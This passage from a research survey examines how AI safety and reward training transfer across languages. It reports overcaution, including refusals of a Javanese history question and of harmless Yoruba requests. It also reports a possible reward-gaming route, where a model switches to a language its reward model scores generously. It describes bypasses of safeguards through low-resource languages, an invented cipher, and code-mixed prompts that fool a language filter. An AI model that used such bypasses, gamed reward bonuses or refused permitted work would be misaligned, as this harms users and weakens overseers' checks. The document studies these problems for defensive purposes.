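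| Language of the test | Llama, trained on translations | Llama, trained on English | Qwen, trained on translations | Qwen, trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 | 79.3 | 75.5 | 78.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 |
| Korean | 67.3 | 71.6 | 68.5 | 72.8 |
| Chinese | 65.6 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 72.2 |

The English reward models did better on average in every language, but they did worse on ordinary chat in Chinese. There, the English Llama model picked the better answer only 54.7% of the time, against 68.7% for the one trained on Chinese translations. With Qwen, the figures were 58.7% and 69.8%. The largest gains from English training came on reasoning questions, many of which involve code or mathematics. The results may differ so much because a correct program is correct whatever language the question is written in, while the quality of a chat reply depends more on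 how it reads in Chinese.

To explain the advantage of English, Hong and colleagues looked at how training had changed the models' activations. They gave each reward model the same passage in five languages and stacked the five resulting lists of numbers into a matrix. They then computed

f = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅)

where the σ's are the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the rows spread out in different directions, with σ₁ the largest. If all five rows point the same way, f is 1. If they are equally long and at right angles to each other, f is 0.2. English training left f closest to its value in the original model, while Korean training raised it most, which means that the five languages had become harder to tell apart inside the model. Some sharing is what makes transfer possible, but a reward model that blurs its languages together loses details it needs for judging.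 With so few reward models to compare, this is a suggestive correlation.

Reusing the English reward model also worked when Hong and colleagues used reward scores to train a chat model. A Qwen model wrote four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a training pair. Pairs chosen by the English reward model gave better results than pairs chosen by the target-language one, except in Chinese, where the two tied. However, an AI judge compared the results, and it may have been biased.

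Plain reuse ignores something the developer usually has, which is unlabelled text in the target language. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, made use of it with a method called DIAL. A part called the critic learns to tell English answers from, say, Korean ones by their activations. The model adjusts its activations to make this harder, while another part learns to predict the English preferences. They justify the method with a bound on the reward model's error:

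error on the target language ≤ error on English + K·W/2

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the English activations would have to move to match the Korean ones, and K limits how fast the reward can change as the activations change. Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on questions and answers from Reddit, translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% with English preferences alone to 66.1% with DIAL, close to the accuracy of reward models trained on labels in those languages.

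Because the target answers are unlabelled, the critic compares all the English answers with all the Korean ones, without separating good from bad. The two collections could match well overall even if some good Korean answers ended up next to bad English ones. The results suggest that this didn't happen much in Korean, but a developer with no labels in the language, as in the Klingon example, couldn't check.

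*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, describes a safety training method called MPO that also avoids collecting preference pairs in every language. MPO is designed to make the reward gap between safe and unsafe answers the same size across languages, so that the distinction learned in a language with many ratings carries over to languages with few.

### Labelling first and translating afterwards

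The other way to apply English ratings to other languages is to translate the rated answers. A rater compares two answers in English, and a program then translates the prompt and both answers into Swahili, for example. The translated pair keeps the rater's label, so nobody has to read Swahili. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) used one of OpenAI's GPT-5 models to translate 3,000 comparisons from an English preference dataset into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali.

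Encoding the rated answers in Base64 would leave the labels exactly as good as before. A translation keeps a label valid only if the better answer is still the better one afterwards. Suppose that raters choose the better English answer 80% of the time, and that in one pair out of ten the translation garbles the better answer so badly that it becomes the worse one. The label then favours the better translated answer with probability

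0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward between the better and worse answers shrinks from ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 to ln(0.74/0.26) ≈ 1.05. Random errors of this kind weaken the preference but reverse it only if they affect more than half the pairs.

Translation errors that follow a pattern do more harm than random ones. If the translation program always uses the wrong Swahili word for a medicine, and English raters prefer answers that name the medicine, the reward model will learn from the labels to favour the wrong word. Translation can also remove the difference a label was based on. When a user asks for a sentence to be corrected, a rater will prefer the answer without the grammatical mistake, but a good translation program may write both answers correctly.

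Wu and colleagues found that reusing a reward model gave an average win rate of 58.8% across all 30 pairings of their six languages, compared with 57.5% for training a new one on translated ratings. Reuse also needs only one reward model for all languages. The difference in quality is small, and the choice may depend more on whether the reward model or the translation program handles the language better. For Swahili, for example, reuse requires a reward model that can process Swahili text, while translating the dataset requires a program that can produce it.

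Translated examples can also cover the wrong kind of material. Wu and colleagues saw this with the example answers that a model imitates before any preference training. Quality fell sharply when they replaced examples in the target language with translations from another language. Most of that loss disappeared when they instead used the original examples translated into the other language and back, which contained translation errors but kept the same kind of material. So translation errors explained only a small part of the loss, and more of it came from differences in the material, since the examples for one language might be news summaries and those for another summaries of how-to articles.

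Translations have a recognisable style, often called translationese, which AI judges tend to favour. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias in 30 languages, with 200 examples in each. The judge, GPT-4o, chose between a text written by a person and a version of it machine-translated into another language and back. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and counted only the cases in which GPT-4o chose the same text both times. It showed little bias in languages with plenty of text online, but in low-resource languages it favoured the machine-translated version much more often.

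The judge tended to prefer texts whose activations were closer to those of English and texts that were easier to predict from an English translation. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a judge with two internal channels. During training, one channel captures these two properties and the other learns to assess quality. Only the quality channel contributes to the verdict. This design reduced the bias and improved accuracy on multilingual benchmarks.

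Labelling first and translating afterwards avoids part of this problem, because both answers in a pair are translations and the labels can't favour translated-sounding text. But the reward model is then trained on no natural Swahili, so it's uncertain how it will score such text. If an AI judge supplies the labels, and one answer sounds natural while the other sounds translated, the bias enters the data directly. Training on such labels would teach a model to write Swahili that sounds like translated English, and a developer who reads only English wouldn't notice. Preferring corrected translations to raw ones, as the CAPO study does, counteracts this bias but requires people who know the language.

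### AI judges in many languages

*mR3* describes AI judges trained on examples in 72 languages. The researchers began with more than 3 million examples from public datasets. A large open model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged each example three times, once with the instructions and its reasoning both in English, once with only the instructions translated into the example's language, and once with both in that language. The researchers kept an example only if all three verdicts were correct. They also dropped those that a smaller model got right every time, and chose 100,000 of the rest for training. Requiring three correct verdicts keeps the data clean, but it removes the examples that the large model gets wrong only when it works in the other language, and those would show most clearly where its command of the language fails.

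The best of the resulting judges, a 14-billion-parameter model, averaged 85.0% on four benchmarks of paired answers, about 0.9 points more than its much larger teacher, GPT-OSS-120B. It scored slightly lower than its teacher on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and safety. The judges did best with English instructions and English reasoning, even when the answers were in another language. This suits a developer without speakers of the language, because English-speaking raters can read the reasoning, although they can't tell whether it describes the answer correctly.

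Twenty native speakers of 12 languages rated parts of this work on a scale from 1 to 3. They gave the trained judge's reasoning in their own languages 2.78 for factual accuracy and 2.67 for logic, compared with 2.06 and 2.05 for the model it was built from. They also rated the factual accuracy of reasoning in the training data, giving 2.97 to English reasoning, 2.87 to reasoning written directly in their own languages, and 2.78 to reasoning translated from English. These are good scores, and the speakers' languages included some that have very little text and were absent from the training data. But at least 60 of the 72 training languages were not checked by a native speaker.

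More English ratings won't necessarily close the remaining gap. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026), an LLM judge scores each answer on separate criteria, and a small module learns from English ratings how to combine these scores into a verdict. The same module is then used for other languages. Performance rose quickly with the first ratings and levelled off at about 20–30% of the English training data, both in English and in the other languages. Beyond that point, the limit is presumably how well the judge reads the other language.

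A judge that reads all languages equally well should give the same verdict on the same content in each. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this in 25 languages by treating each language as a separate rater. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The average was about 0.3, according to *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of how researchers use such judges outside English. With two equally common verdicts, that would mean agreement in only 65% of cases. Consistency was worst in low-resource languages, and neither a larger model nor training on more languages directly improved it.

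A judge can give the same verdict in every language and still be wrong, so its verdicts need to be checked against those of people. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma et al., 2024) compared GPT-4 with human raters in ten Indian languages. When choosing between two answers, people agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.54 and with GPT-4 at 0.49. When they scored a single answer, their agreement with GPT-4 fell to 0.31, although they agreed with each other nearly as well as before.

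These averages also hide differences between languages. GPT-4 had very low agreement with people in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi when choosing between two answers, and it did particularly badly in Bengali and Odia when scoring single answers. Bengali has well over 200 million speakers, so raters are not hard to find. GPT-4 nevertheless ranked the chatbots in much the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.76, because many of its individual errors cancelled out. A developer may therefore be able to use such a judge to find the best model in Bengali. The judge is less suitable for training, because the model will learn any error the judge makes consistently.

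*CroCo* (2026), a study of training models on preferences among their own answers, found that a recent reward model and a recent AI judge outperformed earlier ones on a multilingual benchmark. But the benchmark consists of pairs translated from English, so a judge can do well on it and still misjudge how people actually write in the language, or miss a local custom that never comes up in an English dataset.

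Many researchers don't check an AI judge in every language where they use it. The review found 650 papers that mention AI judges, but only 33 used one to evaluate text in several languages or in low-resource ones. Of these, 23 compared the judge with people or with known answers in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. One team built a judge of dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese and compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers included no check, and three of those used the judge on low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yorùbá. No paper covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language. The review recommends testing a judge on a sample in every language where it will be used, with speakers whose background the researchers describe, and using more than one judge.

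### Scores that depend on the language

AI evaluators can agree on which answer is better and still wrongly score the same answer differently in different languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four AI judges and four reward models the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. The judges' average scores differed between languages by up to about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic received the highest scores, and English, Italian and French were among the lowest. The reward models generally gave higher scores to languages with less web text, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between a language's score and its share of web text.

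The reward model gave higher scores in languages where models perform worse. Zhou and colleagues suspected that it scores answers more generously when it is uncertain. They measured how improbable each answer was under the language model on which the reward model was built, and languages with less probable text did receive higher scores. But uncertainty explains only part of the shift. Language still predicted the score after they controlled for probability, and within a single language, less probable chat answers tended to score lower.

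To see why this matters for some uses and not for others, write the score of an answer as

score = q + b(language)

where q is what the score would be if language played no part, and b is a bonus that depends only on the language. If an evaluator compares two Ukrainian answers, both receive the same bonus and it cancels:

(q₁ + b) − (q₂ + b) = q₁ − q₂

When both answers are in the same language, they get the same bonus, so the better one still scores higher. Ordinary preference data usually pairs answers in the same language, so it can't correct the bonus.

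If a filter accepts every answer that scores above a fixed threshold, lower-quality answers can pass in languages to which the reward model gives a larger bonus. One reward model picked the better answer in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones, but with a single threshold for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. In one example, the prompt asked why free speech leads to hate speech. In both languages, the reward model correctly ranked an answer that challenged the premise above one that accepted it. But the worse answer scored −4.51 in English and was rejected, while its Ukrainian translation scored +3.57 and passed. This effect can let harmful answers in low-resource languages past a filter, in addition to any that result from the model's own weaker refusals.

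Reinforcement learning lies between these two uses. If the model always answers in the language of the prompt, all its answers to that prompt receive the same bonus, so the bonus does not affect which answer training favours. If the model can choose the language, it can raise its score by switching to one with a larger bonus. Zhou and colleagues warn of this possibility but do not test it.

Subtracting an estimate of b for each language, which amounts to setting a separate threshold for each, reduced the differences in acceptance rates by 60.9% on average. Some of the remaining differences arise because scores are more spread out in some languages than in others, and because the shift also varies from one answer to the next. Shifts that vary between answers don't cancel when two answers are compared, so they can reverse the answers' order.

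Separate thresholds also require a program that identifies the language, and users can mislead it. Zhou and colleagues put Hindi text inside an English frame, and the program classified 44% of the mixed prompts as English. Under the English threshold, which was lower, the acceptance rate rose from 50% to 75%.

Estimating b requires the same answers in every language, which Zhou and colleagues could get from professional translators. For a language with no available translators, a developer would have to use machine translation, and AI judges tend to favour machine-translated text over text written by people.

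## Refusal of harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

English ratings can improve summaries and chat in other languages, but a model trained to refuse harmful requests in English may not refuse them in Twi. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) studied this in Twi (Ghana), Hausa (northern Nigeria and its neighbours), Amharic (Ethiopia) and Swahili (East Africa). They considered AI judges too unreliable in these languages to grade the models' replies, so they looked mainly at whether a harmful request in Hausa changes the models' activations in the same way as one in English.

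Their dataset, LoDNA, builds on Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of requests that a responsible model should decline. The team ran the requests through Google Translate, and native speakers corrected the results to produce a literal version. The speakers, all co-authors of the paper, then reworded each request to sound like something people in their community would say. The change can be small, as in a Swahili request for help opening a fake bank account, where the literal version uses "bandia" for "fake" and the adapted one uses "feki", a borrowing from English. For Twi, the team also took a small set of community-written English prompts and moved them to Ghanaian settings.

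Most of LoDNA therefore covers harms first described in English. The adapted wording can show whether a model misses a harmful request phrased in a local way, but not whether it would recognise a slur or scam that exists only in Ghana.

Oppong and colleagues measured three open models: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used a fourth, AfriqueQwen-8B, only for visual comparisons and sample answers. It had extra pretraining on African languages but no safety training.

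### Reading a refusal signal from activations

After a model has read the last token of a prompt, each of its layers holds a list of several thousand numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. Oppong and colleagues averaged these points over harmful English prompts and over safe English prompts, and subtracted:

r(English) = mean(harmful English) − mean(safe English)

They call the result the English refusal direction because Arditi and colleagues linked a similar direction to refusal in 2024. Strictly, the direction separates harmful prompts from safe ones, whether or not the model refused them.

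They computed the same difference for each African language, using safe prompts in that language, and measured how far it points along the English one:

retained signal = 100 × r(language) · r(English) / r(English) · r(English)

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies two lists number by number and adds the results. If harmful English prompts lie ten units beyond safe ones along the English direction, and harmful Twi prompts lie half a unit beyond safe Twi ones, the retained signal is 5%. A negative value means harmful prompts lie on the wrong side of the safe ones. The table gives the retained signal at layer 16 as a percentage, first for literal prompts and then for adapted ones.

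| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1 / 1.9 | −7.4 / −7.6 | −1.2 / 0.5 |
| Hausa | −0.6 / −2.9 | −1.6 / −3.7 | 1.0 / −2.2 |
| Swahili | −7.4 / −7.7 | 27.3 / 27.7 | −1.1 / −2.3 |
| Twi | 3.7 / 2.4 | 5.8 / 4.9 | 8.6 / 6.6 |

The signal is below 10% in 11 of the 12 pairs of language and model, all except Swahili in Llama. For literal prompts, it is negative in six pairs. Adapting the wording made much less difference than changing the language. It weakened the signal in Hausa and Twi in all three models, by about three points at most, and slightly strengthened it in Amharic in Qwen2.5.

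Within each language, the differences for literal and adapted prompts point almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models represent the meaning of the requests but don't pass it on to whatever produces refusals. The high similarity is weak evidence for this because both differences subtract the same set of safe prompts, so anything unusual about that set pushes them in the same direction. Many of the paired requests also share most of their words.

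The safe prompts are a more general problem because they come from different datasets. The English ones come from a safety research dataset, the Hausa and Swahili ones from a multilingual instruction dataset, and the Twi ones from a set of texts with English translations. Each difference between harmful and safe prompts may therefore reflect topic, length and phrasing as well as harm. This could help explain why Twi has a positive signal in every model, even though the models handled it badly.

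### Did the models understand the requests?

Native speakers found a lot of confusion in the answers. Qwen2.5 replied to one Twi request in French and guessed that the request was in Wolof. Mistral's Amharic sample contained no real words. The speakers rated Mistral's understanding as weak in all four African languages, and Llama's as mixed.

Oppong and colleagues cite Mistral's answer to a Swahili request for help selling stolen goods as their clearest case of a model that understood and still complied. But the native speaker wrote in a note on the same example that the model failed to understand the literal version and had only a limited understanding of the adapted one. The reply to the literal version is a muddled passage about Google Translate.

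*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested two of the same models, Llama and Qwen2.5, along with Google's Gemma-2-9B. It used 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages, including Swahili and Amharic but not Twi or Hausa. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with a large share of web text and 43.9% in those with very little. The AI judge used to identify refusals agreed with people on 92.5% of a sample and tended to overcount refusals.

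They derived a harmfulness direction from ten widely used languages and used it to score prompts in the other languages. They measured the separation with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above the chance level of 0.5. Information about harm was therefore still present in the low-resource languages, although harmful prompts in them had lower scores overall.

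A small retained signal can still produce a high AUC. If scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, a gap of two standard deviations gives an AUC of about 0.92, even if the gap in English is many times larger. A negative signal is harder to reconcile with a high AUC, because it should normally put the AUC below 0.5. For Qwen2.5 in Swahili, Oppong and colleagues found a slightly negative signal at layer 16, while Aziz and colleagues found good separation at layer 15. The most likely reason is the data, since Aziz and colleagues took harmful and harmless prompts from the same benchmark. They also derived their direction from ten languages instead of English alone.

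So the models probably do register something about harm in Swahili and Amharic, but how much they understand is a separate question. The table below combines the refusal rates that Aziz and colleagues measured with scores on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model and language | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
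| Qwen2.5, Swahili | 22.9% | 9.0% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5, Amharic | 4.4% | 5.4% | 26.2% |
| Llama, Swahili | 38.6% | 0.8% | 34.5% |
| Llama, Amharic | 9.8% | 7.0% | 30.3% |
| Gemma, Swahili | 86.2% | 1.0% | 28.9% |
| Gemma, Amharic | 72.7% | 14.4% | 23.1% |

Gemma did no better than guessing on the Amharic exam, yet it refused five times as many harmful requests as harmless ones. Recognising that a request is about weapons takes far less Amharic than answering an exam question, and sometimes understanding a single word is enough. A model may therefore know enough of a language to refuse a request but not enough to help with it.

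This matters for how one counts failures. Let c be the share of harmful requests that a model understands well enough to answer, and s the share of those that it refuses. Then

rate of harmful answers = c × (1 − s)

A model that understands every English request and refuses 80% of the harmful ones gives harmful answers to the other 20%. A model that understands only a fifth of harmful Twi requests and never refuses has the same rate of harmful answers. If a later version of the Twi model understands every request but still never refuses, that rate rises to 100%.

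*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 23 percentage points less often in Yoruba, a Nigerian language, than in English, and attributes this to poor comprehension rather than stronger safety. The French reply about Wolof is similar. It is harmless but does not refuse the request, so whether it is a success depends on which of the two one counts.

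### Does a weak signal predict the answer?

Oppong and colleagues also estimated how likely each model was to begin its reply with a standard refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or the Swahili "Samahani". The average probability was 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for adapted ones. They take this as evidence that the weak signal leads to failures in practice.

The results for individual languages don't fit that reading well. Averaged over the three models, the retained signal for literal prompts is slightly below zero in Hausa and about 6% in both Twi and Swahili. Yet a refusal phrase is more than 15 times as likely in Hausa (3.57%) as in Twi (0.23%) or Swahili (0.22%).

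The phrase measure also misses many refusals. When asked in Swahili about the fake bank account, Llama replied that it was unable to open an account. The native speaker considered this reply safe, but it doesn't begin with "Samahani". Aziz and colleagues used different prompts and a judge that read whole answers, and found that Llama refused 38.6% of harmful Swahili requests and Qwen2.5 refused 22.9%. The different prompts are unlikely to explain such a large gap between the two studies. Oppong and colleagues treat the phrase measure as supplementary, since a model that repeats itself or switches language will also score low.

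Within Llama, the signal and the behaviour do agree. Swahili has by far the strongest signal of the four languages, and Llama refuses harmful requests in Swahili much more often than in Amharic. In Qwen2.5, the signals for Swahili and Amharic are almost equal while the refusal rates differ by a factor of five. A developer with no Amharic speakers would like to read the activations in place of the answers, but with this measure they would often be misled. (Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational.)

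### The strongest models and the languages in their safety tests

Small open models are a poor guide to the strongest ones. Gemma is only slightly larger than Llama, but it refused more than twice as many harmful requests in Swahili. MultiJail, an older multilingual safety test, found many more unsafe answers in low-resource languages than in English. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated that test with 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. Among the newer frontier models, the gap between high- and low-resource languages had largely closed, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 0.04 percentage points. The low-resource languages were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, so the result is evidence against extending the Swahili findings to today's frontier models, but the test did not include Twi, Hausa or Amharic.

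Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives a harmless response rate for single requests, which is the share of harmful requests where the answer didn't help with the harm. The requests covered 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The rate was 94.67% without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives a model before the user's message. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, it was 99.53%. Both tests left out the monitors that Anthropic adds in production. The model refused none of the harmless requests in the same languages without a system prompt, and 0.34% on claude.ai. (Anthropic has since released a successor, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so these figures date from September.)

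A pooled rate limits how badly a model can do in any one of the tested languages. If all seven had equally many prompts, a pooled rate of 99.53% means that none can be below 96.7%, even if the other six were perfect. At 94.67%, that lower limit drops to 62.7%. The limit is weaker for smaller groups. There are 112 combinations of language and policy area, and if they were all the same size, one of them could fail 53% of the time on claude.ai without lowering the pooled rate below 99.53%. The pooled rate sets no limit for languages outside the seven.

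Anthropic tested the model's knowledge in many more languages than it used for these requests. On Global-MMLU, Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% across 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. With that average, it could be guessing in at most three of them, even with perfect scores in the rest. On the Swahili and Amharic portions of the same benchmark, the small models scored between 23% and 35%. Fable 5.1 therefore probably reads most of these languages well, and poor comprehension will not keep it from giving a competent harmful answer. A test in seven languages doesn't show that its refusals carry over too, though they may well, as refusals seem to in Swahili for other recent models.

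A developer who wanted to test more languages would find few published datasets. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies published between 2021 and mid-2025. The most common languages other than English were Chinese, French and Italian. The review sorted languages into six classes by their digital resources. About 90% of the datasets included a language from the best-resourced class, and 7.7% included one from the least-resourced class. The review left out papers devoted to a single language, so it may undercount local work. Many of the datasets are automatic translations of existing tests, including some that no speaker of the language checked.

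### More harmful and less useful

*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) argues that speakers of low-resource languages get harmful content that the model would withhold in English, and less help with ordinary requests. The main figures come from an evaluation of GPT-4 by Shen and colleagues (2024). Harmful answers rose from 1% in English to 35% in low-resource languages, with Hausa at 32%, while instruction following fell from nearly perfect to about 80%.

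Part of the loss of usefulness comes from refusals. In an example from Lucas and colleagues, a student asks in Javanese about the mass killings of 1965–66 in Indonesia and the model declines, although it answers the same question in English. They attribute this to safety training based on English, which can cause a model to misclassify a local topic as dangerous and fail to detect a local form of abuse.

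The two harms occur together when comprehension is good but incomplete, even though a model that can't follow instructions is also bad at following harmful ones. If we take the 80% as a rough value for c, a harmful answer rate of 35% means that GPT-4 refused about 56% of the harmful requests it understood. With perfect comprehension and the same refusal rate on understood requests, the harmful answer rate would have been 44%. On this account, better language skills alone would remove the second harm but worsen the first.

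The evidence is old for a claim about current systems. Lucas and colleagues open their paper by saying that GPT-5 will produce ethnic slurs in Javanese, but they cite the 2024 study, which predates GPT-5. *ROK-FORTRESS* also found that the gap had largely closed for frontier models in some languages, including Javanese. The argument still applies to small open models, which are cheap to run and which developers often build into local products.

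They first propose teaching safe behaviour during pretraining instead of adding it afterwards, and cite reductions in harm of 78% to 89% from this approach. They argue that later training can't achieve this because reward models are right only 49–50% of the time in low-resource languages, which is no better than guessing. But this assumes that later training has to use scores in the low-resource language, and behaviour learned from English scores can transfer. Gemma's refusals in Amharic suggest that some of it does, although Gemma's training data may have included other languages.

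They also want the communities affected to define what counts as harm. LoDNA did this for wording, and to a small extent for content in Twi. Deciding who speaks for a community is harder. Lucas and colleagues warn that at least 22 countries require automated content moderation, which governments can use for censorship. Discussion of the 1965–66 killings is suppressed in Indonesia, so a list of harms drawn up by officials could forbid the question the student asked.

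The third proposal is to report resistance to misuse and false refusals together, in every language. This takes little extra work and reveals failures that can't be seen from either figure alone. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba, its highest rate among the six low-resource languages they tested. It also refused 39.8% of the harmless ones, so most of that apparent caution had little to do with harm. The two rates don't show how many of the requests the model understood, which is easier to find out with an artificial cipher than with a living language.

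## An artificial cipher that tests understanding and safety separately

An artificial cipher lets researchers encode harmful and harmless requests with the same rule, teach a model to read the encoded text, and decode its answers exactly. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) did this with eight models and an invented way of writing English. They required the writing system to be reversible and unlike ordinary language. It also had to follow a simple fixed rule, because a model that fails at a hard puzzle may fail for reasons unrelated to safety.

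Results from a real language are harder to interpret because nobody outside the developer knows how much Swahili, for example, a model saw in pretraining, or whether its safety training included any. By contrast, before Llama3-8B and GPT-4.1 mini were taught the invented writing, they answered no exam question correctly in it and gave no harmful answers. Only the particular code is new, though, because the main version is a substitution cipher, a type that appears often in pretraining data.

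Models do seem to use such a rule when there is one. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) replaced some of the words in test questions with unrelated words, using either a reversible rule or an irreversible one. Six models did slightly but consistently better with the reversible rule across four datasets, and their activations contained signs of internal decoding.

### Four measurements for each model

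Let x be a prompt in plain English, T(x) the same prompt in the new writing, and f the model, so that f(x) is its answer. Π is the step that maps an answer back to plain English if any of it is in the new writing. U scores how useful an answer is, which here means whether it is correct, and A is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. This gives four averages:

U_o = mean of U(Π(f(x))), U_t = mean of U(Π(f(T(x))))

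A_o = mean of A(Π(f(x))), A_t = mean of A(Π(f(T(x))))

U_o and U_t are averages over exam questions, and A_o and A_t are averages over harmful requests. If a model's behaviour depended only on what a prompt means, U_t would be close to U_o and A_t close to A_o. Because a point of exam accuracy and a point of harmful answers measure different things, Li and colleagues compare how much each changes rather than their absolute values.

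Π lets the human and AI graders read the answers in English, which was impossible with Twi. Two AI judges scored every answer to a harmful request from 1 to 5, and an answer counted as harmful only if both gave it at least 3. A person checked 100 answers from GPT-4.1 mini and agreed with 96 of the labels.

Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini learned the new writing by fine-tuning (further training on examples). Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5.3 Instant learned it from a long block of examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters. Each test had 100 questions or requests that the models had not seen in training. The table shows the fine-tuned models' results as percentages, first for plain English and then for the new writing. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and GSM8K contains mathematical word problems.

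| Model | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 57.3 / 72.3 | 63.3 / 64.3 | 3.7 / 67.7 |
| Gemma-7B | 78.7 / 65.0 | 54.7 / 55.3 | 18.7 / 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.0 / 68.3 | 75.0 / 4.7 | 3.7 / 67.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.0 / 68.7 | 52.7 / 54.0 | 80.3 / 78.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.0 / 90.0 | 83.0 / 88.0 | 13.3 / 74.3 |

GPT-4.1 mini answers science questions as well in the cipher as in English, but gives harmful answers more than five times as often. Gemini 3 Flash shows the same pattern without fine-tuning. Its ARC-Challenge score did not change and its GSM8K score changed by 2 points, while its harmful answers rose from 2.3% to 43.0%. Claude 4 Sonnet's harmful answers rose from 0% to 12.0%. Li and colleagues call this pattern alignment–utility asymmetry.

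Mistral is an exception because it was not very safe to begin with. In a separate test, *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that Mistral refused only 38% of harmful requests in plain English. Qwen is an exception for a different reason. It could barely do mathematics in the new writing but still gave harmful answers to 67% of harmful requests.

A small difference between U_o and U_t can also hide a loss in both. Llama3-8B's ARC-Challenge score in English fell from 84.3% before training to 57.3% afterwards, so its higher score in the new writing is still well below its original English score. Training also raised GPT-4.1 mini's rate of harmful answers in English from 0% to 13.3%.

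Most of the exam questions are multiple choice, while the harmful requests call for open-ended answers, so the two sets differ in more than harm. Li and colleagues therefore rewrote the 100 harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure and about the same length. For example, a request for an article on trafficking endangered species became a request for one on protecting them. GPT-4.1 mini carried out 99.0% of the harmless versions in English and 98.3% in the new writing. Qwen carried out 85.3% and 83.7%, so it could follow ordinary instructions in the new writing despite failing at mathematics.

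These figures include the share of requests that the model understands, which was missing for Twi. If GPT-4.1 mini understands harmful requests as well as their harmless versions, it withheld harmful help on 87% of the harmful requests it understood in English and 24% of those it understood in the new writing. The increase in harmful answers therefore comes from weaker restraint, not better understanding.

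### Harmful examples in the training data

The main weakness of these results is that 10% of the fine-tuning data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers, all written in the cipher. The prompts for Gemini and Claude contained the same share. The test requests were different, but the models had already seen harmful requests in the cipher being answered. The argument that safety fails to carry over by itself therefore depends on runs without any harmful examples.

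Li and colleagues did this with Llama3-8B and then added harmful examples step by step. The figures are again percentages in English and in the new writing.

| Harmful share of training data | ARC-Challenge | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.3 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| 0% | 69.7 / 72.7 | 1.7 / 40.3 |
| 5% | 61.7 / 71.7 | 2.0 / 61.3 |
| 10% | 57.3 / 72.3 | 3.7 / 67.7 |
| 15% | 67.3 / 77.3 | 4.3 / 74.0 |
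| 20% | 61.3 / 69.7 | 5.3 / 79.7 |

With harmless training data alone, the rate of harmful answers reached 40.3% in the new writing, about 60% of the figure in the main experiment, but stayed at 1.7% in English. Scores on the other two exams were also nearly equal in the two forms, at 42.3% and 41.7% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 67.0% and 64.3% on GSM8K. In one run, the model complied with 41% of requests, refused 10%, and gave unclear replies to the other 49%.

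Gemma-7B also gave harmful answers 17.3% of the time in English and 49.3% in the new writing after harmless training. On HarmBench, a second set of harmful requests, Llama3-8B's rate rose from 4.7% in English to 46.0% in the new writing. The effect was much smaller in three-turn conversations, where Llama3-8B's rate was 12.7% in English and 15.3% in the new writing.

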